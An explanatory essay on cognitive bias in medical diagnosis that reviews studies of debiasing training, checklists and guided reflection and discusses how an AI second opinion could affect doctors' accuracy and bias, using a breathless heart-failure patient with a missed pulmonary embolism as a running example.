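# Can AI assistance reduce bias in medical diagnosis where training has failed?

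## What is bias in diagnosis, and what would it mean for AI to remove it?

Diagnosis means finding out which illness explains a patient's symptoms. A diagnostic error is a diagnosis that is wrong, missed or delayed, given what the doctor could have known at the time. Lost test results, overcrowded wards and atypical diseases cause some of these errors. Others arise in the doctor's own reasoning, where researchers have mainly studied cognitive biases, which are systematic tendencies in judgment that lead to predictable errors. Medical schools and hospitals have tried to teach doctors to avoid these biases, with mixed results. AI systems that read a description of a case and propose a diagnosis now offer a second opinion without trying to change how the doctor thinks. This may well lead to more correct diagnoses, but counting correct diagnoses can't show whether the doctor's judgment has also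 become less biased.

### How often diagnosis goes wrong

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects most people to suffer at least one diagnostic error in their lives (*The economics of diagnostic safety*). Rates per visit or per admission are less settled. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 347 patients on the internal medicine wards of five Swiss hospitals. They found diagnostic errors in 52 of them (15%), 43 of whom came to some harm. The two reviewers first worked separately and agreed on 86% of the records, but nearly all of these were records in which neither found an error. Both independently found an error in only 18 cases, and most of the other errors were identified through discussion.

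Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, counted substantial changes between the emergency department's diagnosis and the one at discharge, which are easier to observe, and found them in 10.1% of 515 patients. They note that published error rates for emergency departments range from 5.7% to 50%. According to *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, the best-known American figure, more than 7 million misdiagnosed emergency patients, is extrapolated from four small studies outside the United States.

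It is even less certain how much of this is due to faulty thinking. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined 100 errors and found cognitive factors in 74% and system faults, such as poor communication, in 65%, so the two often occurred together. Lack of knowledge was uncommon. *Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis* (Tung and Melchiorre, 2022) cites estimates from 32% to 92%, and *Clarifying the muddle* (Amoretti and Lalumera, 2026) mentions an often-quoted figure of up to 28% for errors with cognitive causes alone. These figures differ partly because they measure different things. Marx and colleagues counted an average of 6.7 contributing factors per error, so an estimate depends heavily on whether "cognitive" means one cause among several or the only one. The link between bias and error is also disputed, not least because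 doctors who read the same cases in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and Sherbino, 2016) could not agree on which biases were present, and reported twice as many when the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis.

### One patient, three biases

Suppose a 72-year-old man arrives at an emergency department short of breath. He has had heart failure for years, which means his heart pumps too weakly and fluid tends to collect in his lungs. The triage nurse, who sees him before any doctor, types "short of breath, heart failure". This time the cause is a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung. The clot is easy to miss because new breathlessness is the most frequent symptom of a pulmonary embolism and also a familiar symptom of heart failure. Heart failure also raises the risk of clots, according to *Pulmonary Embolism and Respiratory Deterioration in Chronic Cardiopulmonary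 Disease*, so his history is no reason to stop looking for one.

Anchoring is staying too close to the first answer or piece of information received. The doctor reads the triage line, starts from heart failure, and doesn't move far enough from that diagnosis when the examination findings don't fit it.

Availability bias is judging a diagnosis more likely because a similar case comes easily to mind. If the doctor has treated four people with worsening heart failure that week, this man looks like the fifth. The bias can also lead a doctor to suspect a clot. An earlier study of US veterans' records by Dan Ly found that doctors who had recently had a patient with a pulmonary embolism tested later patients for it more often.

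Premature closure is accepting a diagnosis before checking reasonable alternatives. The doctor prescribes a drug to clear the fluid, writes "heart failure" in the notes and stops looking. Graber and colleagues found this to be the most common single cause in their 100 cases. *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan* reports that these three biases came up most often when doctors in Japan considered ten biases in relation to their own errors.

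In practice the three are hard to separate, and they spread from one doctor to the next. *An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* (Mull, Reilly and Myers, 2015) describes a breathless patient whom an emergency doctor handed over as a case of worsening heart failure. On the third day two junior doctors suggested a lung disease instead, but their senior dismissed the idea. A heart scan, delayed because it was waiting to be read, then showed that her heart was pumping normally. She turned out to have a large clot in her lungs and tuberculosis, and she died. Nobody had used an interpreter to take her history, and her medication list didn't arrive until day four, so bias was not the only problem even in this textbook case.

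Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked in real records for doctors who behaved like the imaginary man's doctor. They studied 108,019 emergency visits by patients with heart failure who came in short of breath. The visits took place between 2011 and 2018 at 104 facilities of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. The study compared visits where the line entered by the triage nurse mentioned heart failure, 4.1% of the total, with visits where it did not. In effect, it compared patients of the same doctor, adjusting for age, earlier clots, cancer, recent surgery, the severity of the heart failure and other differences.

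| Adjusted result | Triage line mentions heart failure | Triage line does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Time to the clot test, if done | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days, including the above | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The last row matters most because it shows that patients with the label were about as likely as the others to have a clot. Yet doctors tested them less and found fewer of their clots on the day of the visit. This is consistent with anchoring but does not prove it, because nurses do not assign labels at random. A nurse may know that a patient comes in every other month with the same trouble, or the patient may tell both nurse and doctor that it is "the heart again", and neither fact would appear in the data. The difference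 is also small, since 0.15 percentage points across some 4,400 labelled visits comes to about seven clots in eight years. Ly and colleagues think that anchoring contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes.

There is also some doubt about whether to call this pattern anchoring. In *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, Martínez and Martínez (2026) use "anchoring" only for giving too much weight to a first piece of information, which may be as arbitrary as a random number. They use "confirmation bias" for cases where a doctor already has a particular disease in mind and looks mainly for evidence that supports it, and they count lopsided test-ordering as a sign of it. The pattern among the veterans, with more heart-failure tests and fewer clot tests, fits that description rather well. The broad sense of anchoring covers both biases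 and has the advantage of applying to a model as well as to a person.

Dual-process theory, which medicine borrowed from cognitive psychology, is the usual explanation for such biases. It divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1), which matches the patient to patterns in memory, and a slow, effortful kind (System 2), which weighs the evidence step by step. Emergency doctors use the fast kind by default. Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, cite research in which doctors formed most of their hypotheses before seeing the patient or within the first five minutes. In dual-process terms, the breathless man's doctor quickly matches him to heart failure and then fails to check the match with slow thinking. Fast thinking can still be reliable. Amoretti and Lalumera give the example of appendicitis with all its classic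 signs, which doctors recognise quickly and usually correctly. Among the veterans, only about one patient in 90 turned out to have a clot, so it is reasonable for a doctor to think of the heart first.

### Where the AI comes in

The AI is usually a large language model (LLM), a system that is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language, such as the models behind ChatGPT. A doctor can see its answer before recording a diagnosis (an AI first opinion) or afterwards (an AI second opinion). The order matters because a doctor may anchor on a first opinion, but will already have a diagnosis to defend when a second opinion arrives.

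Either way, an AI system that removes one bias could introduce another, automation bias. This means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing what it fails to flag, when the available evidence would have allowed a better judgment. Suppose the doctor is considering a scan for clots, but the LLM processes the triage line and returns "worsening heart failure", so the doctor drops the idea. The clot goes unfound, as before. UCSF CODEX's *Primer 3*, a 2025 teaching text on clinical reasoning, lists the related automation complacency alongside anchoring and other biases, and defines it as overconfidence in a machine or process.

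Researchers mostly study these effects with vignettes, written patient cases for testing diagnosis outside the clinic. A vignette lets them change a single line and keep everything else the same, which they could not ethically do with a real patient. *Raising awareness of cognitive biases during diagnostic reasoning* reports an exercise in which students reached the right diagnosis less often when the case contained a conspicuous distracting feature. Vignettes are less realistic than clinical work because participants have no interruptions, no waiting patients and nobody to examine. Results also vary widely from one set of cases to another. Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, reviewed 20 studies, rated 12 of them low in quality, and found that the reported frequency of anchoring ranged from 5.9% to 87.8%. Because the range is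 so wide, a figure for how biased doctors are with AI means little unless the same experiment also measures their bias without it.

### Three routes to a better score

If an LLM's advice leads more doctors to find the clot, it could have done so in three ways. It may have supplied knowledge, for instance by explaining which test would rule out a clot. The doctors may have adopted the LLM's answer without changing their own reasoning. Or the advice may have reduced the influence of the misleading cue, so that the doctors reread the triage line, noticed that it was a label and not a finding, and weighed the evidence as they would have without it. Only the third is debiasing in the strict sense. The patient with the clot benefits in all three cases, but the difference might matter for the next patient if the LLM is wrong about that case or is misled by the same triage note as the doctors.

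An experiment can separate the routes. Doctors with and without AI diagnose two versions of the breathless man's case, with the same history, examination and test results, all of which point to a clot. The triage line reads "short of breath" in the plain version and "short of breath, heart failure" in the misleading one. The gap in accuracy between the versions is the misleading line's effect on accuracy, and debiasing means shrinking this gap. The numbers below are invented.

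| Invented results: share of doctors who find the clot | Plain version | Misleading version | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70% | 50% | 60% | 20 points |
| AI supplies knowledge | 80% | 60% | 70% | 20 points |
| AI weakens the pull of the cue | 70% | 66% | 68% | 4 points |
| Doctors adopt the answer of an AI that the cue misleads | 84% | 60% | 72% | 24 points |
| Doctors adopt the answer of an AI that the cue does not mislead | 82% | 82% | 82% | 0 points |

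In a trial that reported only averages, the AI that supplies knowledge would rank above the one that weakens the cue, even though the first leaves doctors exactly as biased as before. An AI that is itself biased by the cue raises both accuracy and bias. Real trials are hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, researchers scored doctors before and after AI assistance. Only 12% answered the opening question correctly beforehand, and many of the later gains came on that question. Accuracy improved, but any of the three routes could have produced the improvement.

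The bottom row of the table shows a weakness in the test. The gap disappears even though no doctor reasons differently, because the doctors copy an AI that the triage line did not affect. To detect copying, the experiment needs some cases in which the AI's advice is deliberately wrong. On these, doctors who copy would score far below the 70% they managed alone on the plain version (perhaps 35%, which is also an invented number), while doctors whose own judgment had improved should stay near 70%. The experiment also needs cases in which the triage label is right and the man does have worsening heart failure. An AI that taught doctors to distrust every triage note would close the gap on the clot cases but cause new errors on these.

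The first route can overlap with the third, because telling a doctor that heart failure raises the risk of clots adds knowledge but also weakens the label's influence. Easy cases can also distort the result. If nearly everyone already solves the plain version, almost any help must go to the misleading one, so the gap narrows whether or not anyone has become harder to mislead. Martínez and Martínez, writing about bias experiments without AI, also want a record of what doctors suspected before they saw the cue. An AI second opinion supplies part of that record, the doctor's diagnosis before the advice. The larger obstacle is sample size, since a balanced trial needs about four times as many answers to detect a change in the gap as to detect a change of the same size in the average.

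## Does teaching clinicians about bias reduce diagnostic error?

Small samples have also limited research on a much older remedy, debiasing training, which teaches doctors about biases and ways to counter them in the hope that their later judgments improve. It usually includes a cognitive forcing strategy, a rule or prompt that makes a person stop and consider alternatives before deciding. For example, the doctor treating the breathless man might learn to always name two other possible causes before writing "heart failure" in the notes. Some researchers have instead given doctors a prompt to use during the case, so that they don't have to remember a lesson. Reviewers often group the two approaches together, but their results have been rather different.

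### Seminars, workshops and a year of lessons

In *The Effectiveness of Cognitive Forcing Strategies to Decrease Diagnostic Error*, Sherbino, Yip and colleagues (2011) ran the first study of whether training in forcing strategies affects diagnosis. They gave 56 senior medical students a 90-minute seminar on availability bias and search satisficing, a form of premature closure in which the doctor finds one problem and stops looking for a second. Forty-seven students took a test straight afterwards, and nine took it two weeks later.

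A short evidence review for emergency medicine, *Poor evidence on whether teaching cognitive debiasing, or cognitive forcing strategies* (Oliver, Oliver and Body, 2017), gives the detailed results. On cases that resembled those in the seminar, 64% of the students who took the test immediately looked for a second diagnosis, and 30% found an uncommon diagnosis that was correct. On less similar cases, the figures were 55% and 17%. Among the nine students who waited two weeks, only 22% and 11% looked for a second diagnosis on the two types of case. Sherbino and colleagues concluded that students applied the strategies poorly and soon forgot them. They may be right, but 22% of nine students is two people, and without a control group we can't tell whether the seminar helped anyone.

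In 2014, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues published a larger study with a control group, *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*. Students took the emergency medicine course in groups of 15 to 18. The first eight groups attended the seminar, and the next three had the same 90 minutes for private study. A curriculum change then ended recruitment early, leaving 145 trained students and only 46 controls. More than three weeks after the seminar, they all sat an exam with six test cases hidden among its 48 questions. Two cases had two correct diagnoses, such as a hand X-ray showing both a broken bone and a dislocated fingertip. Two had an uncommon diagnosis that was easy to mistake for a common one, such as a lung abscess that looked like pneumonia. The last two had only one diagnosis and were included to identify students who searched too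 much.

The seminar made no clear difference on any of them. In the cases with two diagnoses, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the controls looked for the second. In both groups, 45% found the less common diagnosis. In the cases with only one diagnosis, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the controls reported a second. Both groups were at least as ready to add a diagnosis when the patient had one problem as when the patient had two, so "keep looking" was probably not the advice they needed.

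Sceptics cite this study most readily, but Sherbino and colleagues did not assign students at random and could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points. They acknowledge that they may have missed a smaller one. For the uncommon diagnoses, a rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) from about 16 points worse to 17 points better. They also suggest that students may have been the wrong people to train. A forcing strategy interrupts fast thinking, but beginners still work through most cases slowly, so experienced doctors might benefit more.

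Smith and Slack (2015), in *The effect of cognitive debiasing training among family medicine residents*, tested training in the clinic rather than in an exam. Residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty, attended a workshop where they learned to recognise biases and practised forcing strategies. Senior doctors judged the residents' work on real patients before and after the workshop. They agreed with the resident's diagnosis in 63 of 85 visits (74%) before it and 45 of 58 (78%) afterwards. A similar rough calculation puts the true change between 11 points worse and 18 points better. Residents became no better at noticing when they were at risk of bias (51% before, 57% after), and the senior doctors spotted a bias the resident had missed about as often as before (12% before, 9% after).

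One of the four outcomes improved. When residents recognised a risk of bias, they had an acceptable plan for dealing with it in 36 of 43 visits before the workshop and in all 33 afterwards. They had learned how to respond to a bias they noticed, but they still failed to notice it in nearly half of the visits. Smith and Slack had no control group, and agreement with a senior doctor is an imperfect measure of being right, because both doctors may anchor on the same triage note. But they observed residents with actual patients, which few others in this field have done.

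A longer course might work better than a single session, but Reilly, Ogdie and colleagues (2013), who tested one in *Teaching about how doctors think*, report no measure of whether residents diagnosed patients more accurately. They taught 48 second-year residents about bias and diagnostic error in three parts over a year, and 38 finished. The residents' average score on a 13-question test about biases rose from 8.26 to 9.26, a modest gain for a year's work, while third-year residents who had not taken the course scored 7.69. In videos of clinical scenarios, every resident could name at least one bias and suggest a way to counter it. The workshop results, however, suggest that knowing about biases and noticing one's own are different skills.

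### The SLOW trial

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tried something simpler that doctors could use on each case. The word SLOW reminds doctors to slow down, and its letters stand for four prompts. S stands for "Sure?", to counter overconfidence, and L for "look, lacking, link". O stands for "opposite", to counter anchoring, and W for "worst-case scenario", to stop doctors from ending the search too early. With the breathless man, "opposite" would prompt the doctor to ask what speaks against heart failure, and "worst-case scenario" might well bring a clot to mind.

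In the online trial, a computer randomly assigned volunteers, from medical students to senior doctors, to solve ten cases with or without the tool. O'Sullivan and Schofield had written each case to trigger a particular bias. After each case, the tool group had to complete a checklist of the SLOW prompts before continuing, while a clock on the screen counted up to create some urgency. The tool group got 2.8 of the ten cases right on average, and the control group got 3.1. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.94 cases worse to 0.45 better with the tool.

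In separate interviews, 20 students and doctors at an Edinburgh hospital talked through the same cases. Three quarters of them used the tool, and they liked it. O'Sullivan and Schofield heard many of them reconsider the case from the beginning, and thought the participants' plans for the patient became safer even when the first diagnosis was no more accurate. They also give two reasons to distrust this impression. Thinking aloud may itself make people think slowly, with or without a tool, and the interviewer had known some of the participants for years.

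The trial may not have given the tool a fair chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield had calculated that they needed about 168 participants to detect an improvement of one case in ten. They recruited 300, but most gave up after a question or two or typed nonsense, and only 76 remained for the analysis (the tables show 74). Those who stayed may not have used the tool properly. It was meant to slow people down, but the tool group took 1,472 seconds and the control group 1,359, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if the difference was real, it comes to 11 seconds per case, including the time spent filling in the checklist. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants simply clicked through the tool.

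Some of the cases were also too hard to show much improvement. All but one of the participants got the case on base rates (how common a disease is to begin with) wrong, and about 90% failed two others. Any benefit from the tool would therefore have to appear mostly in the other seven cases.

Despite the small sample, the result counts against the gain of a full case that O'Sullivan and Schofield had hoped for, at least among people who finish an online test, because the upper end of the interval is 0.45 cases. A modest benefit is still possible. Going from 3.1 correct cases to 3.5 would be an improvement of about one eighth, which a hospital would welcome from an intervention as simple as a four-letter mnemonic.

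### A course that halved errors

In 2016, Jenkins and Youngstrom reported a far better result in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Cognitive Debiasing Improves Assessment and Treatment Selection*. Their trial involved 137 mental health professionals in the United States, with an average of 8.6 years of experience, and focused on bipolar disorder in children. The disorder involves periods of mania (abnormally high mood and energy) and often depression. Clinicians both miss it and diagnose it in children who do not have it. Everyone watched a short online presentation about the disorder. The training group also learned about common errors in diagnosing it and ways to avoid them, including symptom checklists, the question "what else might this be?" and a simple method for calculating probabilities. The whole training took less than half an hour.

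All participants then assessed the same four written cases. The training group made 1.5 errors on average and the control group 3.0, which is a very large effect for this field. In three of the cases, participants had to recognise mania or consider it as a possibility.

| Case | Error with training | Error without |
|---|---|---|
| Girl of 14 with depression, who may have had mania before | 23% | 69% |
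| Boy of 7 with mania and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | 29% | 59% |
| Girl of 11 with classic mania | 61% | 82% |

Clinicians who had just heard a lot about bipolar disorder might simply have become quicker to suspect it, which would improve all three results without any change in bias. The remaining case makes this explanation less likely. It described a boy with some signs of the disorder, and participants had to estimate the probability that he had it. To calculate the right answer, Jenkins and Youngstrom started with the 6% rate in outpatient clinics, or odds of about 0.064. They multiplied these odds by 2.5 because a relative had the disorder and by 2.3 for the boy's score on a questionnaire, which gives odds of 0.37, or a probability of 27%. The training group's average estimate was 34%, which was lower than the control group's 46% and closer to the right answer.

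However, participants had also just learned the method behind the 27%. The first case in the table counted as an error unless the clinician asked about past mania, which the course had also taught them to do. Because the course combined knowledge of the disorder with teaching about bias, the trial cannot show which of the two improved their answers. The test immediately followed the course and covered only the disorder they had studied, so it is also unknown whether they would have done better a month later or when diagnosing anxiety in an adult.

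There is some doubt about the comparison. Another 107 people looked at the study's website but did not continue, and Jenkins and Youngstrom could not examine who they were. The final groups had 56 and 81 members. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about one time in 25, so perhaps more people abandoned the longer presentation and those who stayed were keener. This is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

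Jenkins and Youngstrom tested for racial bias using matching versions of each case, which is also the design needed to measure the effect of a misleading triage note. Half of the participants read about a black child and half about a white child with the same symptoms. The diagnoses did not differ, so there was no racial bias for the training to reduce. For the other biases, they had no version of the case without the detail meant to trigger the bias, and neither did the SLOW trial or the two seminar studies. Even a clear improvement on those cases would not have shown whether the participants had become less biased or just better at diagnosing the cases.

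### Prompts during the case

Guided reflection has the best evidence of these methods. Before deciding, the doctor lists the findings for and against each possible diagnosis. The breathless man's doctor would list what fits heart failure and what doesn't, then do the same for a clot and perhaps for pneumonia. The doctor would then have to include any finding they had passed over because it didn't fit.

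Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, pooled studies of reflection and found an improvement of 0.38 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.52. An improvement of this size would move a doctor from the middle of the group to ahead of about 65% of it.

Saposnik and colleagues cite a seemingly larger effect, with odds ratios of 2.31 for first-year residents and 2.03 for second-year residents, which would mean that reflection roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis. However, the intervals (1.89 to 2.73 and 1.49 to 2.57) are exactly symmetrical, which is normal for average scores but not for odds ratios, so the figures may be mislabeled average scores.

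Other prompts seem to help less. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) combines 29 studies of such tools, with 2,732 students and professionals. The results varied widely until the reviewers removed three studies in which participants had first trained with the tool. In the remaining studies, accuracy improved by an average of 0.20 standard deviations (0.10 to 0.29), enough to put an average doctor ahead of 58% of the group. The reviewers call this effect small but clinically important, and found no kind of tool or user with a larger one.

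Checklists are the most familiar prompts because of their success in surgery and aviation. Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, found 14 studies that measured whether a checklist improved diagnosis. Seven reported an improvement, six did not and one had mixed results. Only two of the six randomised trials were positive, compared with four of the five studies that used a weaker design, comparing the same people before and after they had a checklist.

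The type of instruction on a checklist also seems to matter. Five of the seven studies of checklists with specific tasks, such as measuring each interval on an ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), found fewer errors, compared with four of the ten studies of checklists with prompts about thinking. Some checklists contained both. In one of the two randomised trials that found a benefit, a checklist for reading X-rays raised the share of abnormalities that readers found from 41.9% to 50.1% on images with more than one abnormality. In the other, participants who rechecked their ECG readings with a checklist corrected 27% of their errors, compared with 4% without it. Readers could follow either checklist without having to recognise a bias.

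A checklist that prompts clinicians about their thinking can improve scores in one study and not in another, as happened with the mnemonic TWED. Its letters stand for threat to life or limb, what else or what might be wrong, evidence, and "dispositional factors" such as tiredness or a chaotic ward. Hartigan and colleagues mention a mnemonic checklist of this type among the successes. In the first study that Al-Khafaji and colleagues describe, people who used TWED scored 18.5 out of 50 on five cases, and those without it scored 12.5. A similar study with ten cases found no improvement.

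A prompt helps doctors only on the cases where they use it, and a busy emergency doctor has little time to fill in columns for every patient. Teaching people to reflect unprompted would be more practical. *Teaching medical students to apply deliberate reflection* (2024) is somewhat encouraging. On three later cases, students who had learned the procedure remembered more of the findings related to their diagnosis than other students did, a sign that they had thought about those findings. The groups did not differ in this way on three further cases that the researchers had announced as difficult, possibly because the warning alone made the other students think harder. It is not yet known whether students who have learned to reflect also reach more correct diagnoses.

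### Why the reviews disagree

In *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (2016), Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of courses, checklists, forcing strategies, reflection and instructions given during a test. They wrote that the field was close to being able to recommend these methods to teachers. The most consistent successes came from five studies of guided reflection. In *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, Norman (2016) concluded that teaching people to recognise biases was "ineffective in reducing errors", but credited methods that help doctors reorganise their medical knowledge with small but consistent benefits. A reader could accept both findings and use guided reflection on the ward while dropping lectures on biases such as anchoring.

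Prakash and colleagues collected 44 studies with 4,380 medical professionals, including studies of workshops on bias, but judged that only the studies of reflection were sound enough to combine. They found some promising results with immediate feedback and contrasting examples, and described the effectiveness of the remaining strategies as unknown. A positive headline about "cognitive interventions" can therefore be based only on studies of reflection.

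*Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* (Ludolph and Schulz, 2018) gives the most favorable count, with 60 of 87 studies at least partly successful. But O'Sullivan and Schofield note that only 13 of the 87 were aimed at health professionals. Many of the studies dealt with optimistic biases, such as the belief that one is less likely than others to fall ill. "Partly successful" is also a generous standard. Smith and Slack's workshop might meet it because one outcome in four improved, even though the residents' diagnoses did not.

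Studies also differ in whom they test, though Lambe and colleagues found that the evidence came largely from people early in their careers, who are still learning medicine and may use fast thinking less than specialists do. A method that works for them might do little for a specialist with 20 years' experience, or the reverse, as Sherbino and colleagues suspect. The 2022 review of workplace tools found no significant difference between subgroups, but small studies often have too few participants to detect one.

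Studies of this training also measure different outcomes, which adds to the confusion. In a lecture for residents, *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, Ginsburg (2025) describes the research as mixed but tending to show a benefit "over a variety of outcome measures". This is accurate, but a higher score on a quiz about biases, a better plan for handling a bias and a correct diagnosis all count as benefits, and only the last directly helps the patient. Martínez and Martínez also consider forcing strategies promising against anchoring, whereas *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis*, a review for teachers, describes the effects of many current methods on accuracy as limited or absent.

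Newer studies have not settled whether teaching reduces diagnostic error, because they mostly measure other outcomes. In *Effects of a 60-Minute Lecture About Diagnostic Errors for Medical Students*, Yamashita, Tago and colleagues (2024) looked at how a lecture changed students' views of what causes errors. In *The Misdiagnosis Tracker*, Mutlak, Saqer and colleagues (2025) ran a single-group study in which 65 final-year students analysed 20 diagnostic errors and reflected on them.

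The largest of the newer projects, *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback*, followed 1,066 students at five North American medical schools through 12,400 simulated cases. After each case, the students received feedback on their reasoning and choice of tests, so they were practising diagnosis rather than learning about biases. They got 20.1% of the diagnoses wrong overall and improved with practice. There was no comparison group, so it's impossible to tell how much they would have improved anyway over the same months of medical school.

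### How strong a claim of failure

A trial that finds no significant difference does not show that there is none. To show that training has no useful effect, researchers would have to specify the smallest benefit worth having, then run a trial large enough to rule it out. None of the studies of general courses on bias described above comes close to doing this. Suppose a seminar raised the share of students who find an uncommon diagnosis from 45% to 50%. With one such case per student, a trial would need about 1,600 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Sherbino and colleagues had 145 students in one group and 46 in the other. Testing each student on more cases would reduce the number needed, but hardly to the size of that trial.

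The same problem affects tools like SLOW. If the true benefit is 0.20 standard deviations, as in the review of workplace tools, a trial needs about 390 people in each group to detect it reliably. O'Sullivan and Schofield had fewer than 40. Judging by the width of their confidence interval, a benefit of that size would have been about 0.3 cases out of ten in their trial, which lies inside the interval. Their negative result is therefore compatible with the positive pooled estimate, and we would expect a run of small negative trials even if most of these tools helped a little.

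A small benefit would be worth having, because a short course is cheap and each doctor goes on to see thousands of patients. But teaching hours are limited, and lists of biases take time from subjects such as lung disease, so it seems fair to ask the course's advocates to show that it works. Oliver and colleagues searched for evidence in emergency medicine, found only the two studies by Sherbino's group, and concluded that no study supported the experts' recommendations. They still called it an ethical imperative to act on expert opinion and keep refining the teaching, though opinion is weak support for so strong a claim.

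Norman's description of the training as "ineffective" is stronger than the data support. He co-authored both seminar studies, which tested a single session on students and could have missed a sizeable gain. Hardly anyone has tested whether repeated training improves experienced doctors' diagnoses of real patients. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes that studies of how clinicians think have mainly used experiments and simulations. The gap is wider still in nursing, where only five of the 77 studies of bias in a review cited by *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* tested any remedy.

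The case against bias training is strongest for brief, general courses, in which students hear about several biases and then face unrelated cases weeks later. The evidence counts against large benefits from these courses, but they may still have small ones. It does not extend to guided reflection, which improves accuracy while doctors are using it, or to courses on a single disorder, for which the only randomised trial found a large effect on the day of the course. It is fair to say that "training has failed" if this means that nobody has yet shown that general courses on bias reduce wrong diagnoses.

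## Why does training about bias so rarely help?

A course on bias helps a patient only if the doctor gets several things right long after the course ends. According to Hartigan and colleagues, the doctor must know the common biases, detect one at work, decide to intervene and apply a suitable remedy, without becoming unable to decide. If a doctor had a 70% chance of managing each step (an invented figure), they would complete all four only 24% of the time. Some researchers think doctors mostly fail to notice their biases, while others think doctors cannot apply a general lesson to a particular patient. Still others doubt that bias is the main problem, either because doctors more often lack knowledge or because reviewers tend to find biases in any case that ended badly.

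### Noticing one's own bias

The bias blind spot is the tendency to notice bias in other people more readily than in oneself. The breathless man's doctor just sees a patient with heart failure, so a lesson about anchoring doesn't seem to apply. According to *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, clinicians reason quickly and partly unconsciously, so they are not fully aware of their steps or errors. This would explain why the residents in Smith and Slack's workshop learned how to respond to a bias but still often failed to notice one. EMOttawa, an emergency medicine blog, concludes that doctors can't rely on themselves to know when to switch to slow thinking.

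The evidence for a blind spot in doctors is mostly indirect, though, and they do seem to have some sense of when they are wrong. Norman and colleagues' 2016 review describes an experiment in which residents diagnosed cases as fast as they could and then chose which to revisit. They had been slower on the cases they got wrong and were more likely to revisit those, yet they changed their diagnosis in only 8% of them. *Adieu Bias*, a study of training on reasoning puzzles, describes something similar outside medicine. People who give a biased answer often seem to sense that it is not fully justified, but they don't know how to reach the right one. Telling them only whether they were right does little to help.

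Extra care doesn't seem to be enough either. Norman, Sherbino and Dore (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, asked some residents to be careful, thorough and reflective, and others to answer as quickly as possible. The careful residents spent 30% more time on each case but were no more accurate. A doctor who notices that something is wrong with a diagnosis still has to work out the right one.

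### Applying a general warning

The advice "beware of anchoring" applies to every patient, so it doesn't help a doctor pick out the one who needs a second look. It also doesn't help the doctor decide what to look for. Norman and colleagues cite a study that compared two checklists. One had users check whether they had considered the flaws of fast thinking, and the other listed 25 diagnoses that might explain the case. Only the list of diagnoses improved accuracy.

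In psychology, transfer means applying a lesson in a new setting. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) argue in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* that training is useful in practice only if its effects last and carry over to other contexts. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* describes training that did both. It taught high school students about causal illusions, in which people see a cause where there is none, and six months later it still had an effect on a task with a different setting and content.

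However, in both tasks the students had to judge whether one thing caused another, and the same check worked each time. Cases of anchoring in medicine have much less in common. A doctor needs to know about clots to catch one that has been labelled "heart failure", and about lung abscesses to catch one that looks like pneumonia. A doctor told to "consider alternatives" in either case still has to know which alternatives to consider.

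### Not knowing or not considering

Norman and colleagues think this missing knowledge explains more errors than bias does. In their review, they compared the two explanations' predictions. If biases in fast thinking cause most errors, slower thinking should prevent them, and experience should make little difference. If missing knowledge causes most errors, experienced doctors should make fewer of them, and extra time alone should not help much.

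Norman and colleagues found more support for the view that diagnostic errors come from gaps in knowledge than for the view that they come from bias. Instructions to slow down had mostly failed, and doctors who took longer over a case were often less accurate, although this may only mean that hard cases take longer. Senior residents usually made fewer errors than junior ones, but accuracy among practising doctors tends to fall slightly with age, which fits the knowledge account less well. The researchers also found little direct evidence that bias causes diagnostic errors. Of 213 studies of bias in medical decisions, they judged that only 15 examined its role in such errors. They accept that both causes probably contribute and that existing research cannot show how the two interact.

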